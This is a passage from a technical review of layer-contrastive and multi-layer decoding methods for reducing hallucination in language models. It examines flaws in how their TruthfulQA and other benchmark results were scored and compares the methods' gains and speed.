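The average entropy was 1.37 for the full model's predictions and 11.75 for the early layer's. Llama 3.1 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so the highest possible entropy is log 128,256, or about 11.76, which would require every token to have the same probability. On average, only 0.43 of the early layer's top 25 tokens were also in the full model's top 25.

If the early prediction were exactly uniform, every token would have a probability of 1/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary. DoLa's score would then be

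log q_last(v) − log(1/V) = log q_last(v) + log V

The term log V is the same for every token, so it can't change the ranking, and softmax cancels it. The plausibility constraint never discards the top token. Without a repetition penalty, DoLa would therefore give the same output as greedy decoding. In the example above, Seattle would keep its lead of 0.45 to 0.40.

The early layer's real predictions are only approximately uniform, but the differences are small. If its logits roughly follow a bell curve, an entropy 0.012 below the maximum corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.15. Subtracting these logits would typically change the ratio between two tokens' probabilities by about a fifth. That could sometimes reverse a lead of 45% to 40%, but hardly ever one of 60% to 30%. DoLa may still matter occasionally, because the entropy figure is an average and the early layer may be less flat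 on some prompts.

The flat predictions also make the rule for choosing a layer fail. When Yu and colleagues tested DoLa with Llama 3.1 on TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, the rule consistently selected the lowest layer available, which was layer 16 in the upper half of the model's 32 layers and layer 0 in the lower half. A nearly uniform prediction is very far from a confident one, so the rule selects the layer that the output map decodes least well. The logit lens usually has this weakness with early layers, and the divergence measure doesn't distinguish it from a real change of answer.

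### A scoring method that rewards long answers

Much of DoLa's apparent gain on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA came from how Chuang and colleagues computed the scores. They left out the final softmax for this test because the results were better without it. LLaMA-7B's MC2 score was 40.6% without DoLa, 52.2% with DoLa and the softmax, and 63.8% with DoLa and no softmax. They disclosed the omission and pointed out that DoLa beat the baseline either way.

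*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) explains why omitting the softmax matters. Ordinary log-probabilities are never positive, so an extra token cannot raise an answer's total score. DoLa's raw scores were all positive, so each extra token raised the total, which favoured longer answers. For some TruthfulQA questions, the longest option is the true one.

The uniform case shows how such a bonus can arise. Without the softmax, the constant log V no longer cancels, so it is added to an answer's score once per token. For the original LLaMA's vocabulary of 32,000, log V is about 10.4. Suppose a true answer has 12 tokens, a false one has 8, and every token has a log-probability of −2. The totals are −24 and −16, so the false answer scores higher. Adding log V for each token raises the totals to about 101 and 67, and the true answer then scores higher because it is longer.

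Da Silva and colleagues confirmed that length alone could produce the gains. They took the unmodified models' logits, shifted them so that all were positive, added 20 to each and left out the softmax. No earlier layer was involved. The table shows the MC2 scores:

| Model | Unmodified | DoLa with softmax | DoLa without softmax | Unmodified plus constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 40.6% | 52.0% | 61.8% | 61.5% |
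| Pythia 6.9B | 37.2% | 52.5% | 59.7% | 58.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 43.4% | 43.9% | 62.4% | 61.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 48.1% | 48.2% | 62.8% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.8% | 48.8% | 63.4% | 64.9% |

For the last three models, DoLa has almost no effect when the softmax is included. When the softmax is left out, DoLa seems to add 15 to 19 points, and the constant does about as well.

Some later papers may have inherited the problem. In *LayerCake* (2025), which uses DoLa as a baseline, Llama 2 13B scores 29.9% on MC1, 63.3% on MC2 and 31.0% on MC3. Da Silva and colleagues tested the 7B version and got 32.1%, 62.4% and 30.5% without the softmax, but 28.9%, 43.9% and 20.7% with it. The *LayerCake* figures look much more like the results without the softmax. An MC2 score above 60% for DoLa on a model of this age is therefore a reason to check how the researchers added up the token scores.

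Results of published comparisons with DoLa vary for other reasons too. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method that chooses the contrasting layer based on how the model distributes its attention. The method's best MC2 score for LLaMA-7B, 62.8%, is well above the paper's own result for DoLa but below the 63.8% that Chuang and colleagues reported for DoLa in 2023. In the same comparison, DoLa had the best MC1 on LLaMA-33B and 65B.

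### Independent replications

With the softmax restored, Da Silva and colleagues tested DoLa on ten models from seven families, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. DoLa clearly improved MC1 for two of them, from 25.7% to 31.8% for Llama 7B and from 22.5% to 26.1% for Pythia 6.9B. For the other eight, the change ranged from −5.0 to +1.8 points. The 1.8-point gain, for Qwen 2 7B, was the only one above half a point, and it is doubtful because the paper gives two baselines for that model, one higher than DoLa's score.

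On FACTOR's news passages, only Llama 7B gained more than about a point, rising from 58% to 63%, so it was the only one of the ten models to improve clearly on both tests. Pythia's score fell from 51% to 48%.

These figures should favour DoLa because they use each model's best setting on the test questions, out of four groups of layers and six values of the plausibility constraint. Most of the smaller models scored best on TruthfulQA with no constraint. Without a constraint, subtracting a uniform prediction should reproduce the baseline exactly, and several models score very close to the baseline. MC1 is 31.58% for Mistral 7B and 25.09% for OLMo 7B, with or without DoLa.

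Da Silva and colleagues have a further explanation for the failures. In most of the models they examined, the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers are both low in the early layers and start to rise at the same layer. An earlier layer therefore doesn't help distinguish the two answers, even if the output map decodes it accurately. They also considered whether a second stage of training on higher-quality text causes this pattern, but OLMo's released training checkpoints already showed it after 100 billion tokens, well before that stage. It is still unclear why the first Llama model benefits from DoLa and its successors don't.

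Multiple-choice tests don't measure what a model would write, but *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Sun, 2026) evaluated written answers. Llama 3 8B Instruct answered 200 TruthfulQA questions, and another model judged the answers. With greedy decoding, 61.0% were both true and informative. Seven versions of DoLa scored between 58.0% and 60.0%, or two to six fewer such answers. This difference is too small to show that DoLa does harm, but none of the versions produced the double-digit gains reported in 2023. Asking the model to reason step by step raised the score to 73.0% on the same questions.

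One of Sun's versions always subtracted layer 16, while another could choose any layer from 16 to 31, and both scored 60.0%. This fits the finding about layer choice, since the two versions would be the same method if the rule always picked the lowest layer available.

Sun's experiment has two limitations. Sun had to rewrite DoLa because the official code doesn't support Llama 3, and only one judge scored the DoLa answers. The single judge matters because scores can vary widely between judges. Three judges scored the same model's greedy answers to the full benchmark at 61.1%, 50.6% and 39.4%. Sun suggests, but didn't test, that instruction tuning may already provide much of the benefit that methods like DoLa could add. But Da Silva and colleagues found no gain for the base version of Llama 3 8B either, so the model family is a more likely reason.

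### A higher combined score with more false answers

Yu and colleagues also ran DoLa on the open-ended version of TruthfulQA, and at first sight their results contradict the replications:

| Model (instruction-tuned) | True answers | Informative answers | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.86% → 79.11% | 42.03% → 66.46% | 37.34 → 52.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.81% → 72.03% | 44.68% → 74.18% | 37.90 → 53.43 |
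| Llama 3.2 1B | 73.42% → 57.34% | 51.27% → 89.24% | 37.64 → 51.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 78.23% → 78.10% | 76.46% → 91.14% | 59.81 → 71.18 |

DoLa raised the combined score for Llama 3.1 8B by 15 points, as large a gain as in the original experiments. But the share of false answers also rose, from 11% with greedy decoding (88 of 790 questions) to 21% with DoLa (165 questions). A reader who saw only the combined score would wrongly conclude that DoLa reduces hallucination in this model.

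The combined score here is the product of the two averages, but the actual share of answers that were both true and informative also rose. That share was at most 42% with greedy decoding, because only 42% of answers were informative, and at least 46% with DoLa. If every uninformative answer counted as true, as refusals do, DoLa added about three true and informative answers for every two false ones. That trade might be acceptable in some applications, but it is not a reduction in factual hallucination.

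It is also odd that DoLa changed so many answers in a model where it subtracts an almost uniform prediction. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, the effect was as small as the derivation implies. The share of exact matches rose from 67.00% to 67.29% for the 8B model and changed by 0.16 points or less for the others. Something else probably affected the open-ended TruthfulQA answers, most likely the repetition penalty.

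Yu and colleagues ran DoLa in Hugging Face's Transformers library. Its penalty also applies to tokens in the prompt, according to the code comments copied in *hf transformers repetition penalty* (wassname, 2026). The TruthfulQA prompt tells the model to reply "I have no comment" unless it is certain, so the penalty applies to every word of that refusal from the start of the answer. A penalty of 1.2 lowers a logit of 15 to 12.5, which makes the token about 12 times less likely relative to one that is not in the prompt. This should lead to fewer refusals, more informative answers and more false ones, as in the table.

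This explanation works only if greedy decoding ran without the penalty. Yu and colleagues say they applied a penalty of 1.2 to their own method, as DoLa and other baselines do, but they don't say whether they applied it to greedy decoding. If they also applied it there, a nearly uniform subtraction could hardly have raised the share of informative answers by 24 points.

The 2023 experiments leave the same question open. All four LLaMA models refused less often with DoLa, and their prompt also suggested the refusal. In Chuang's *Code for the paper "DoLa"*, the baseline and DoLa commands differ only in the list of layers, and the instructions don't mention the penalty. On two sets of reasoning problems, Chuang and colleagues found that the penalty helped DoLa but hurt ordinary decoding, so it can't account for DoLa's advantage there. They report no such comparison for TruthfulQA's open-ended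 questions. Running greedy decoding with a penalty of 1.2 on the same prompts would settle the question and take little compute.

In the DoLa paper's chatbot comparison, the models sampled at a temperature of 0.7, and GPT-4 preferred DoLa's responses, especially for LLaMA-13B and LLaMA-33B. This comparison has a different confound, because the plausibility constraint alone could have improved the responses, as it could have in the tests on image-and-text models. A fair baseline would sample with the same constraint.

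### Pruning layers instead of stopping early

Yu and colleagues designed their own method, PruneCD, to subtract a more informative prediction. It produces this weaker prediction by skipping a few of the model's middle layers while still running the last ones, which turn the vector into the form that the output map needs. In their comparison, the pruned model's predictions had an average entropy of 2.27, compared with 1.37 for the full model, and an average of 15.5 of its top 25 tokens were also in the full model's top 25.

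PruneCD chooses the layers once, before the model is deployed:

1. The software removes one layer at a time and measures MC1 on TruthfulQA.
2. It ranks the layers by how much MC1 drops without them.
3. It selects the layers with the largest drops, between three and eight of them for a model with 32 layers.

To save time, the software tests only the half of the layers whose removal least harms the model's ability to predict ordinary text. The idea is that a wrong date or surname leaves a sentence fluent, so the best layers to remove are those that matter for facts but not for fluency.

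During decoding, PruneCD scores each token v as log p_full(v) − λ log p_pruned(v), with the usual plausibility constraint. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B incorrectly names Herbert Henry Asquith as the prime minister who followed Arthur Balfour. DoLa gives the same wrong answer, while PruneCD gives the correct one, Campbell-Bannerman.

The table compares greedy decoding with PruneCD:

| Model | True answers | Informative answers | MC1 | TriviaQA | GSM8K |
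|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88.9% → 92.8% | 42.0% → 85.2% | 38.6% → 42.8% | 67.0% → 67.5% | 77.2% → 81.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 84.8% → 91.4% | 44.7% → 65.7% | 31.0% → 36.1% | 52.3% → 53.4% | 66.0% → 70.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73.4% → 66.5% | 51.3% → 87.5% | 26.8% → 27.6% | 33.4% → 34.2% | 35.9% → 39.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 78.2% → 85.1% | 76.5% → 90.9% | 47.1% → 48.1% | 65.6% → 66.6% | 51.6% → 54.1% |

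Unlike DoLa, PruneCD raised both the share of true answers and the share of informative answers in three of the four models. It made false answers more common in the smallest model. The combined score for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 37.3 to 79.0.

However, that jump overstates the improvement in the information users get. Yu and colleagues report that with PruneCD the model often outputs "I have no comment" followed by an explanation of its uncertainty, which the judges can count as both true and informative. An explained refusal may well be more useful than a bare one, but it is still an abstention, and Yu and colleagues don't report how many of the answers were of this kind.

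Another reason for caution is that DoLa uses TruthfulQA to choose the layers. The paper refers to a validation set but does not explain whether or how it differs from the 790 questions in the final results. Even if the two sets share no questions, the method selects layers by their effect on TruthfulQA's style of question, so it should look best on that benchmark.

The TriviaQA results are therefore more informative about factual recall, and the gains there are 0.5 to 1.1 points. On Natural Questions, another set of short factual questions, the gains are 0.6 to 0.7 points. Yu and colleagues also searched a much lower range of contrast strengths for these tests, with λ between 0.1 and 0.3, compared with 1.0 to 1.5 on TruthfulQA. This suggests that a contrast strong enough to greatly change TruthfulQA scores does not help ordinary recall. When they fixed λ at 0.2 for all tasks, the 8B model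 still gained half a point on TriviaQA.

The gains on GSM8K's mathematics problems are larger, at 2.6 to 4.6 points, even though the removed layers were supposed to be the ones responsible for facts. Removing them may damage the model's general ability, in which case PruneCD works more like ordinary contrastive decoding with a weaker model. Removing the same number of layers at random would help distinguish these possibilities, but the paper doesn't include this control.

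### Speed

DoLa needs only one run through the model, so most of the extra work is applying the output map to the candidate layers. Chuang and colleagues measured a 1% to 8% increase in time per token. Yu and colleagues measured 35.8 tokens per second with greedy decoding and 30.8 with DoLa, which is about 16% more time per token, but they don't say which model they timed. Sun estimates that DoLa takes about 1.3 times as much computation as greedy decoding for Llama 3 8B.

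The larger vocabulary of newer models may explain the difference. Llama 3's output map has four times as many columns as the original LLaMA's. Kaplan estimates that using this map once takes as much computation as 2.5 layers, so eight candidates would add the equivalent of 20 layers to a 32-layer model. The slowdown may be smaller in practice, because the hardware can read the map from memory once and apply it to all the candidates.

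PruneCD ran at 33.7 tokens per second, faster than DoLa, even though it needs a second, nearly complete run through the model. The software runs the full and pruned versions as a batch of two, which adds little time when the hardware has spare capacity. A busy server with batches already full of other users' requests would have less spare capacity. The pruned version omits three to eight of 32 layers and needs 75% to 91% as much layer computation as the full one, so using PruneCD for every request could nearly halve such a server's throughput.

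## Later methods that draw on many layers

DoLa compares the last layer with a single earlier one, which in newer models may predict almost nothing. Later methods use more of the network. Some combine all the layers or follow each token's score from layer to layer. Others decide token by token when to contrast layers, or check the middle layers for signs of a problem. Most raise scores on TruthfulQA in the papers that introduce them, but the gains on other tests are usually smaller. Other papers that later re-ran three of these methods often found no improvement. When papers report results with the layer signal switched off, much of the gain often remains.

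### SLED: adjusting the final logits with every layer

A model's last layer usually predicts the next token better than its earlier layers do. Zhang, Juan and colleagues (2024), in *SLED*, reason that the change in the logits from an earlier layer to the last should therefore point roughly towards the truth. Their method, Self Logits Evolution Decoding, uses these changes to estimate a target distribution and moves the final logits part of the way towards it:

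1. The software applies the output map to every layer. It keeps the k tokens with the highest final logits and gives all others a very low logit, such as −1000.
2. For each earlier layer n, it calculates the change in the logits, z(N) − z(n), where N is the last layer.
3. For each kept token v, it measures the cosine similarity between this change and e(v) − p(n), the direction that would move layer n's prediction towards v. Here p(n) is that layer's prediction, and e(v) is a prediction that gives v a probability of 100%. Negative similarities become zero, and the software squares the rest.
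4. It adds up each token's squares over all the earlier layers, then divides by the overall total. The result is the target, m.
5. It adjusts the final logit of each kept token:

z′(v) = z(v) − α × (p(v) − m(v))

Here p(v) is the token's final probability, and α, the evolution rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has only two earlier layers and two plausible answers for the capital of British Columbia:

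| | Vancouver | Victoria |
|---|---|---|
| Logit, first layer | 4 | 2 |
| Logit, second layer | 2 | 3 |
| Logit, last layer | 5 | 4.6 |
| Final probability | 60% | 40% |
| Target | 34% | 66% |
| Adjusted logit, α = 1 | 4.74 | 4.86 |

Victoria gained more than Vancouver after the first layer, and Vancouver gained more after the second. The first change favors one answer more clearly, so SLED gives it more weight and chooses Victoria.

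SLED's step changes the gap between two logits by less than 2α, so with α = 1 it cannot make a token overtake a rival that is more than about seven times as probable. The reasoning behind the target holds only on average. When the last layer is wrong, the logits may have moved towards the wrong token, and SLED would then reinforce the error.

*Making LLMs more accurate by using all of their layers* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), Google's description of SLED, illustrates the method with an arithmetic problem. Ash buys six toys at 10 tokens each, with 10% off for buying four or more. An ordinary model may write "6 x 10 = 60", but with SLED it writes "6 x 10 x 0.9 = 54". Rashtchian and Juan attribute this to many intermediate layers predicting "x" instead of "=" after "6 x 10". Their explanation doesn't quite match the formula, which favours tokens that score higher in the last layer than in an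 earlier one. If an earlier layer favoured "x" more strongly than the last layer did, the formula would count that layer towards "=". In a similar example in the original paper, "x" is predicted by the estimates calculated in step 3, not by the layers themselves.

SLED raised the share of true answers on the open-ended version of TruthfulQA by 3 to 23 points in six Llama 2 models. All six refused less often, so the gains cannot have come from more refusals. On GSM8K's math problems, the gains were under one point.

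The gains on FACTOR, 5 to 9 points for the same models, seem to come mostly from step 1. On a subset of that benchmark, Llama 2 7B scored 52% with ordinary decoding and 68% with SLED's best settings. It still scored 66.5% with k = 20 and α = 0.01, although no kept logit can then change by more than 0.01. Llama 2 7B Chat scored 64% with ordinary decoding and 72.5% with the same α, which equalled its best result. Any reference answer containing a token outside the top 20 receives a very large penalty, which apparently helps identify the altered passages. The penalty wouldn't help greedy decoding, which never picks such a token.

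Rashtchian and Juan report accuracy gains of up to 16% and about 4% more decoding time than DoLa. Zhang, Juan and colleagues measured a larger slowdown relative to greedy decoding. With every layer included and k = 20, the time per token was 1.3 times as long for Llama 2 7B and 1.7 times as long for Llama 2 70B.

### Following the growth of each token

END, short for cross-layer entropy enhanced decoding, looks at each candidate token separately. Wu and colleagues designed it to favour tokens whose probability rises sharply in the higher layers. For each token v, the software divides its probability at each layer by the sum of its probabilities over the chosen layers, then calculates the entropy of the result:

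q(ℓ) = p(ℓ, v) / Σ p(i, v)

H(v) = −Σ q(ℓ) log q(ℓ)

The entropy is low if most of the total comes from a few layers, as happens when a token's probability rises suddenly. END multiplies the token's final probability by exp(−λ × H(v)), where λ sets the strength of the adjustment. The paper's formula for H(v) omits the minus sign, which would reverse the effect, but the intended sign is clear from the text.

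Suppose Sydney has probabilities of 0.40, 0.42, 0.44 and 0.45 at four successive layers, while Canberra has 0.01, 0.02, 0.10 and 0.40. Their entropies across the layers are about 1.39 and 0.73. With λ = 1, Sydney's score is 0.45 × 0.25 = 0.11 and Canberra's is 0.40 × 0.48 = 0.19, so END picks Canberra. END would give the same advantage to a wrong name whose probability rose just as late.

For Llama 2 7B Chat, END raised the share of true answers on TruthfulQA from 58.4% to 66.7% and cut refusals from 20.3% to 5.5%. Exact matches on TriviaQA rose from 44.4% to 46.9%. For Qwen2 7B, refusals fell from 34.2% to 8.6%, but the share of false answers rose from 26.4% to 29.3%, so the result was worse than the combined score suggests. END also disrupted the text generated by an older Mistral model, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that the method needs a model whose predictions are already reliable.

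*DeLTa* (He, Takase and colleagues, 2025) extends the trend in each token's logits instead of measuring its sharpness. It fits a straight line to the logits over the upper layers and uses the line's value at an imaginary later layer. If Olympia's logit rises from 10 to 12 to 14 over the last three layers, while Seattle's rises from 14 to 14.3 to 14.6, Seattle leads at the last layer. One layer later, the lines put Olympia ahead, at 16 to Seattle's 14.9.

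He and colleagues also tested the plausibility constraint without the line, which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

| Test, Llama 3.1 8B | Unmodified | Constraint only | DeLTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 50.0% | 53.8% | 53.8% |
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 16.4% | 16.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true answers | 50.8% | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| GSM8K | 42.8% | 47.8% | 50.1% |

Extending the trend added nothing on the two tests of factual recall, though it does seem to help somewhat with reasoning. The constraint can't change greedy output, so the baseline almost certainly used random sampling. Greedy decoding might have achieved the same gain without the slowdown. DeLTa took five times as long per token on this model.

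An earlier method, *Entropy Guided Extrapolative Decoding to Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* (Das, Jin and colleagues, 2024), combines a similar extrapolation with DoLa's subtraction. It extrapolates token probabilities that rise or fall steadily from layer to layer, but only when the last layer's prediction changes abruptly. It uses entropy to choose which layer to subtract. On TruthfulQA, the method raised LLaMA-7B's MC1 score from 25.6% to 36.1%, compared with 32.2% for DoLa. LLaMA-33B's score fell from 31.7% to 29.9%. Extrapolation without subtraction raised LLaMA-7B's score to only 26.8%.

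The entropy rule also depends on the benchmark. Das and colleagues subtract the layer with the lowest entropy for every question in TruthfulQA and the layer with the highest entropy for all other datasets. Using the highest-entropy layer on TruthfulQA lowered LLaMA-7B's MC1 to 30.2%. A chatbot would have to classify each question before applying this rule.

### Choosing when and where to contrast

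Subtracting an earlier layer's predictions at every token can disturb words that were already right. ActLCD uses a small trained network to select the tokens where the subtraction is applied. In *Active Layer-Contrastive Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Model Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o mark the wrong parts of model answers and used these marks to label the tokens that needed the subtraction.

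The network first learns to imitate the labels. Reinforcement learning then refines its choices, with a reward of 1 for a needed contrast, 2 for correctly omitting the contrast, −1 for an unnecessary contrast and −5 for a missed one. During generation, the network chooses between DoLa's scores and the ordinary logits at each token. The language model's weights stay fixed, but developers have to collect labels and train the extra network.

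The share of true answers on TruthfulQA rose by 5 to 13 points in all five general-purpose models. The labelling prompts contain TruthfulQA's questions and reference answers, so the network may have learned that benchmark's typical mistakes. On 120 LongFact prompts, the share of true claims rose by 0.2 to 2.2 points.

The most useful test measures how often models invent software packages, because the model writes its own answer and each package can be checked against a package index. ActLCD lowered the hallucination rate in 17 of 18 combinations of model and programming language. For Llama 3.1 8B, the rate fell from 23.0% to 16.2% in Python and from 11.1% to 8.6% in JavaScript. The exception was GLM-4 in JavaScript, where it rose from 9.6% to 13.1%. Uniform contrast was much less reliable. For example, DoLa raised CodeGemma's rate in JavaScript from 12.9% to 22.4%.

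*Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* keeps DoLa's contrast at every token but uses attention to choose which layer to subtract. It tests three rules, which pick the layer whose attention over earlier tokens differs most from the last layer's, is spread most widely, or is most concentrated. The third rule gave LLaMA-7B the best MC2 of the three but an MC1 of 33.4%, compared with 34.6% for DoLa's own rule.

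In newer models, the choice of rule hardly mattered. For Llama 3.1 8B, MC1 was 35.5% or 35.6% under all four rules, including DoLa's own, compared with 31.6% for ordinary decoding. Nearly uniform predictions in the candidate layers would explain why the rules scored alike, but the gain over ordinary decoding would then have to come from something else, such as the plausibility constraint or the scoring method.

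### Penalising disagreement between the middle layers

CoCoA (Confusion and Consistency Aware decoding) compares short passages instead of single tokens. In *Listen to the Layers*, Subbalakshmi, Ujjal and colleagues (2026) start from the hypothesis that the vectors for a correctly recalled fact stay stable through the middle third of the network, while those for a hallucination keep changing.

When only one token is plausible, the model uses greedy decoding, so CoCoA leaves its most confident errors alone. When several tokens are plausible, the model continues from each of them to produce candidate spans. For each span S, the software averages the tokens' vectors at every middle layer. It then computes D(S), the average cosine distance between consecutive layers, and scores the span:

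score(S) = log p(S) × [1 + α × D(S)]

Because log p(S) is negative, more disagreement lowers the score. With α = 1, a span with a log-probability of −2 and a disagreement of 0.3 scores −2.6. A span with a log-probability of −2.3 and a disagreement of 0.05 scores about −2.4, so it ranks higher despite its lower log-probability.

Subbalakshmi and colleagues also ran the method with the penalty off, so that it compared spans by probability alone:

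| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, TruthfulQA | Greedy | CoCoA, penalty off | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 66.0% | 76.3% | 80.0% |
| Refusals | 13.5% | 23.3% | 22.1% |
| True answers, excluding refusals | 60.7% | 71.9% | 73.7% |
| Informative answers | 57.3% | 55.4% | 62.8% |

Most of the increase in truthfulness came from comparing whole spans, and part came from extra refusals. The penalty did more for informativeness.

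The results varied between models. In Qwen2.5 14B, this version of CoCoA raised refusals from 22.5% to 37.3%, and the combined score fell from 42.7% to 40.2%. A variant that compares each middle layer with the last one raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's news summaries that were truthful from 73.1% to 76.9%.

### DESCAPE: a warning before the token is chosen

DESCAPE looks for a signal that a candidate token is likely to start a chain of errors. Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, switched off the feed-forward blocks in one group of neighbouring layers at a time and measured how much the probability of correct answers fell. The most important group was layers 12 to 18 in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and layers 20 to 26 in Mistral 7B. They then defined a signal for each candidate token:

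δ(v) = log p_full(v) − log p_without(v)

The second term is the token's log-probability with that group switched off. The signal was close to zero for words such as "the" and higher for names and numbers. Very high values were more common among hallucinated tokens.

Computing δ directly takes a second run through the model, so a small trained probe estimates it from the vector at the end of the group. The software keeps the five best partial answers at each step and scores each new token as follows:

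score(v) = log p(v) − 0.5 × max(0, δ(v) − 3) + bonus

The bonus is 0.3 if δ(v) is at least 0.5 but below 3, and zero otherwise. In one of the paper's examples, greedy decoding names Finland as the country in Northern Europe with the best school test results since 2015, while DESCAPE correctly names Estonia. Suppose Finland has a probability of 50% and a δ of 5, while Estonia has a probability of 25% and a δ of 2. Finland's score is then −0.69 − 1 = −1.69, and Estonia's is −1.39 + 0.3 = −1.09.

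PruneCD favours the tokens that lose the most probability without certain layers. DESCAPE partly reverses this reasoning by penalising tokens that lose too much. Both could be right over different ranges of probability loss, but neither pattern is a general sign of truth.

The factual precision score for biographies written by Llama 3.1 8B rose from 47.1 to 67.2, the largest reported gain. The score rose by less than one point for the other two models. On TruthfulQA, the share of true answers changed by −0.9 to +1.4 points, and most of the increase in Llama's combined score came from more informative answers. The estimated signal gave slightly better combined scores than the exact one in all three models, so the signal may not be the only cause of the gains.

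Ryu and colleagues measured a time per token 1.10 times that of greedy decoding, but this figure depends on stopping the search early. In a test on 100 TruthfulQA questions, removing early stopping raised the time from 27.5 to 56.1 milliseconds.

### Results side by side

The table gives the papers' own figures. An asterisk marks methods that did worse in at least one later re-run than in the original paper. Times are relative to ordinary decoding.

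| Method | Model | TruthfulQA | Another test | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLED* | Llama 2 7B Chat | True answers: 59.2% → 67.1% | GSM8K: 21.1% → 21.2% | 1.3–1.5× |
| END* | Llama 2 7B Chat | True answers: 58.4% → 66.7% | TriviaQA: 44.4% → 46.9% | 1.1× |
| DeLTa | Llama 3.1 8B | True answers: 50.8% → 51.5% | TriviaQA: 50.0% → 53.8% | 5.1× |
| Extrapolative decoding | LLaMA-7B | MC1: 25.6% → 36.1% | FACTOR, Wikipedia: 58.6% → 63.1% | — |
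| ActLCD* | Llama 3.1 8B | True answers: 42.0% → 52.7% | LongFact, true claims: 84.7% → 86.6% | 1.4× |
| Attention-guided, most concentrated | Llama 3.1 8B | MC1: 31.6% → 35.5% | FACTOR, Wikipedia: 63.9% → 67.1% | 1.2× (LLaMA-7B) |
| CoCoA | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | True answers: 66.0% → 80.0% | Truthful news summaries: 73.1% → 76.9% | 1.3× |
| DESCAPE | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | True answers: 62.9% → 62.0% | Biographies, precision: 47.1 → 67.2 | 1.1× |

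The results in this table can't be used to rank the methods. Before any modification, versions of Llama 3.1 8B give true answers 42% to 66% of the time, a wider spread than any gain in the table. The papers use different prompts and judges, and some test the base model while others test the instruction-tuned one. *LayerCake*, which also varies the contrast by token, is even harder to compare because its figures for DoLa are doubtful.

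Re-running the methods avoids some of these differences. Zhang, Chen and colleagues contacted SLED's developers and closely reproduced its reasoning results on Llama 2. They then tested SLED on five other models. It changed the share of true answers on TruthfulQA by −2.2 to +0.7 points, and it lowered recall on LongFact for all five models. However, they had tuned SLED on GSM8K, so other settings might have worked better on TruthfulQA.

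Ryu and colleagues re-ran the three methods marked with an asterisk in the table below. FreshQA includes questions about recent events. TriviaQA is scored by word overlap.

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | TruthfulQA, true answers | FreshQA, strict | Biographies, precision | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 62.9% | 30.0% | 47.1 | 54.6 |
| SLED | 57.1% | 15.7% | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| END | 60.5% | 13.8% | 37.2 | 35.4 |
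| ActLCD | 61.5% | 31.0% | 43.2 | 69.3 |
| DESCAPE | 62.0% | 29.2% | 67.2 | 55.6 |

None of the methods beat greedy decoding on all four tests, and none produced more true answers on TruthfulQA. The losses were smaller on Qwen2.5 7B, where END slightly raised the share of true answers. Poor settings may explain some of the worst results. Wu and colleagues used a λ of 1 to 3 for open-ended answers but 0.25 to 0.5 for TriviaQA, so using one value for both could worsen results.

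Whether SLED or DoLa scores higher can depend on the repetition penalty, even when both use the same one. Zhang, Juan and colleagues tested both methods with Llama 2 13B on StrategyQA, a set of multi-step reasoning questions. Without a penalty, SLED scored 66.8% and DoLa scored 65.6%. With a penalty of 1.2, SLED fell to 60.9% and DoLa rose to 67.2%.

### How far the evidence reaches

Most of these experiments used open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, though the tests of SLED and END went up to 70 billion. Nearly all the papers rely heavily on TruthfulQA, and several tuned their settings separately for each benchmark. Long answers appear mainly in the LongFact and biography tests. Few experiments included reasoning models, although Rashtchian and Juan list GPT-OSS among the models that SLED improved. Newer methods such as *TRACE* (2026) still use evidence from several layers to find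 corrections.

The developers have partly answered the criticism about tuning. Ryu and colleagues used the same settings for all three models and all five benchmarks. SLED uses all the layers at once, so users don't have to choose a layer range as they do with DoLa, and Zhang, Juan and colleagues reported gains in Llama 2, Llama 3, Gemma and Mixtral. These tests make it less likely that the gains depend on one lucky setting or one model family. However, the results for Llama 3, Gemma and Mixtral came only from TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions and FACTOR, where discarding unlikely tokens can raise the score without improving what the model writes.

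The largest omission in these papers is a test of abstention, meaning whether the model declines to answer when it lacks the fact. Several papers count refusals, but mainly to show that a method avoids them. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that END cannot help a model recognise what it doesn't know. Ryu and colleagues say that DESCAPE doesn't distinguish missing knowledge from a failure to use knowledge the model has, and they leave using its signal to trigger abstention for future work.

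## Detecting unsupported answers while the model runs

Language models still give many false answers after changes to decoding. A detector scores each answer as the model writes it, so that the software can warn the user, look for evidence or withhold the answer. The score can come from token probabilities, disagreement among repeated samples, the model's internal vectors or outside evidence. Changing the decoding can disrupt the first three.

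Researchers usually report a detector's performance as AUROC, the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen wrong answer a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

### Token probabilities

The signal that takes the least extra computation is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which the model already computes. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, give the example of a sentence about what the Bank of Canada will do to interest rates. If "raise" has a probability of 60%, "cut" 30% and "hold" 10%, the entropy is 0.90 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If one word had 90%, the entropy would be about 0.4 nats.

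Anyone running an open model can read these probabilities, but companies that host closed models often reveal only some of them. In tests for *From Tokens to Semantics*, GPT-5.4 returned only one candidate per token, too few to calculate entropy.

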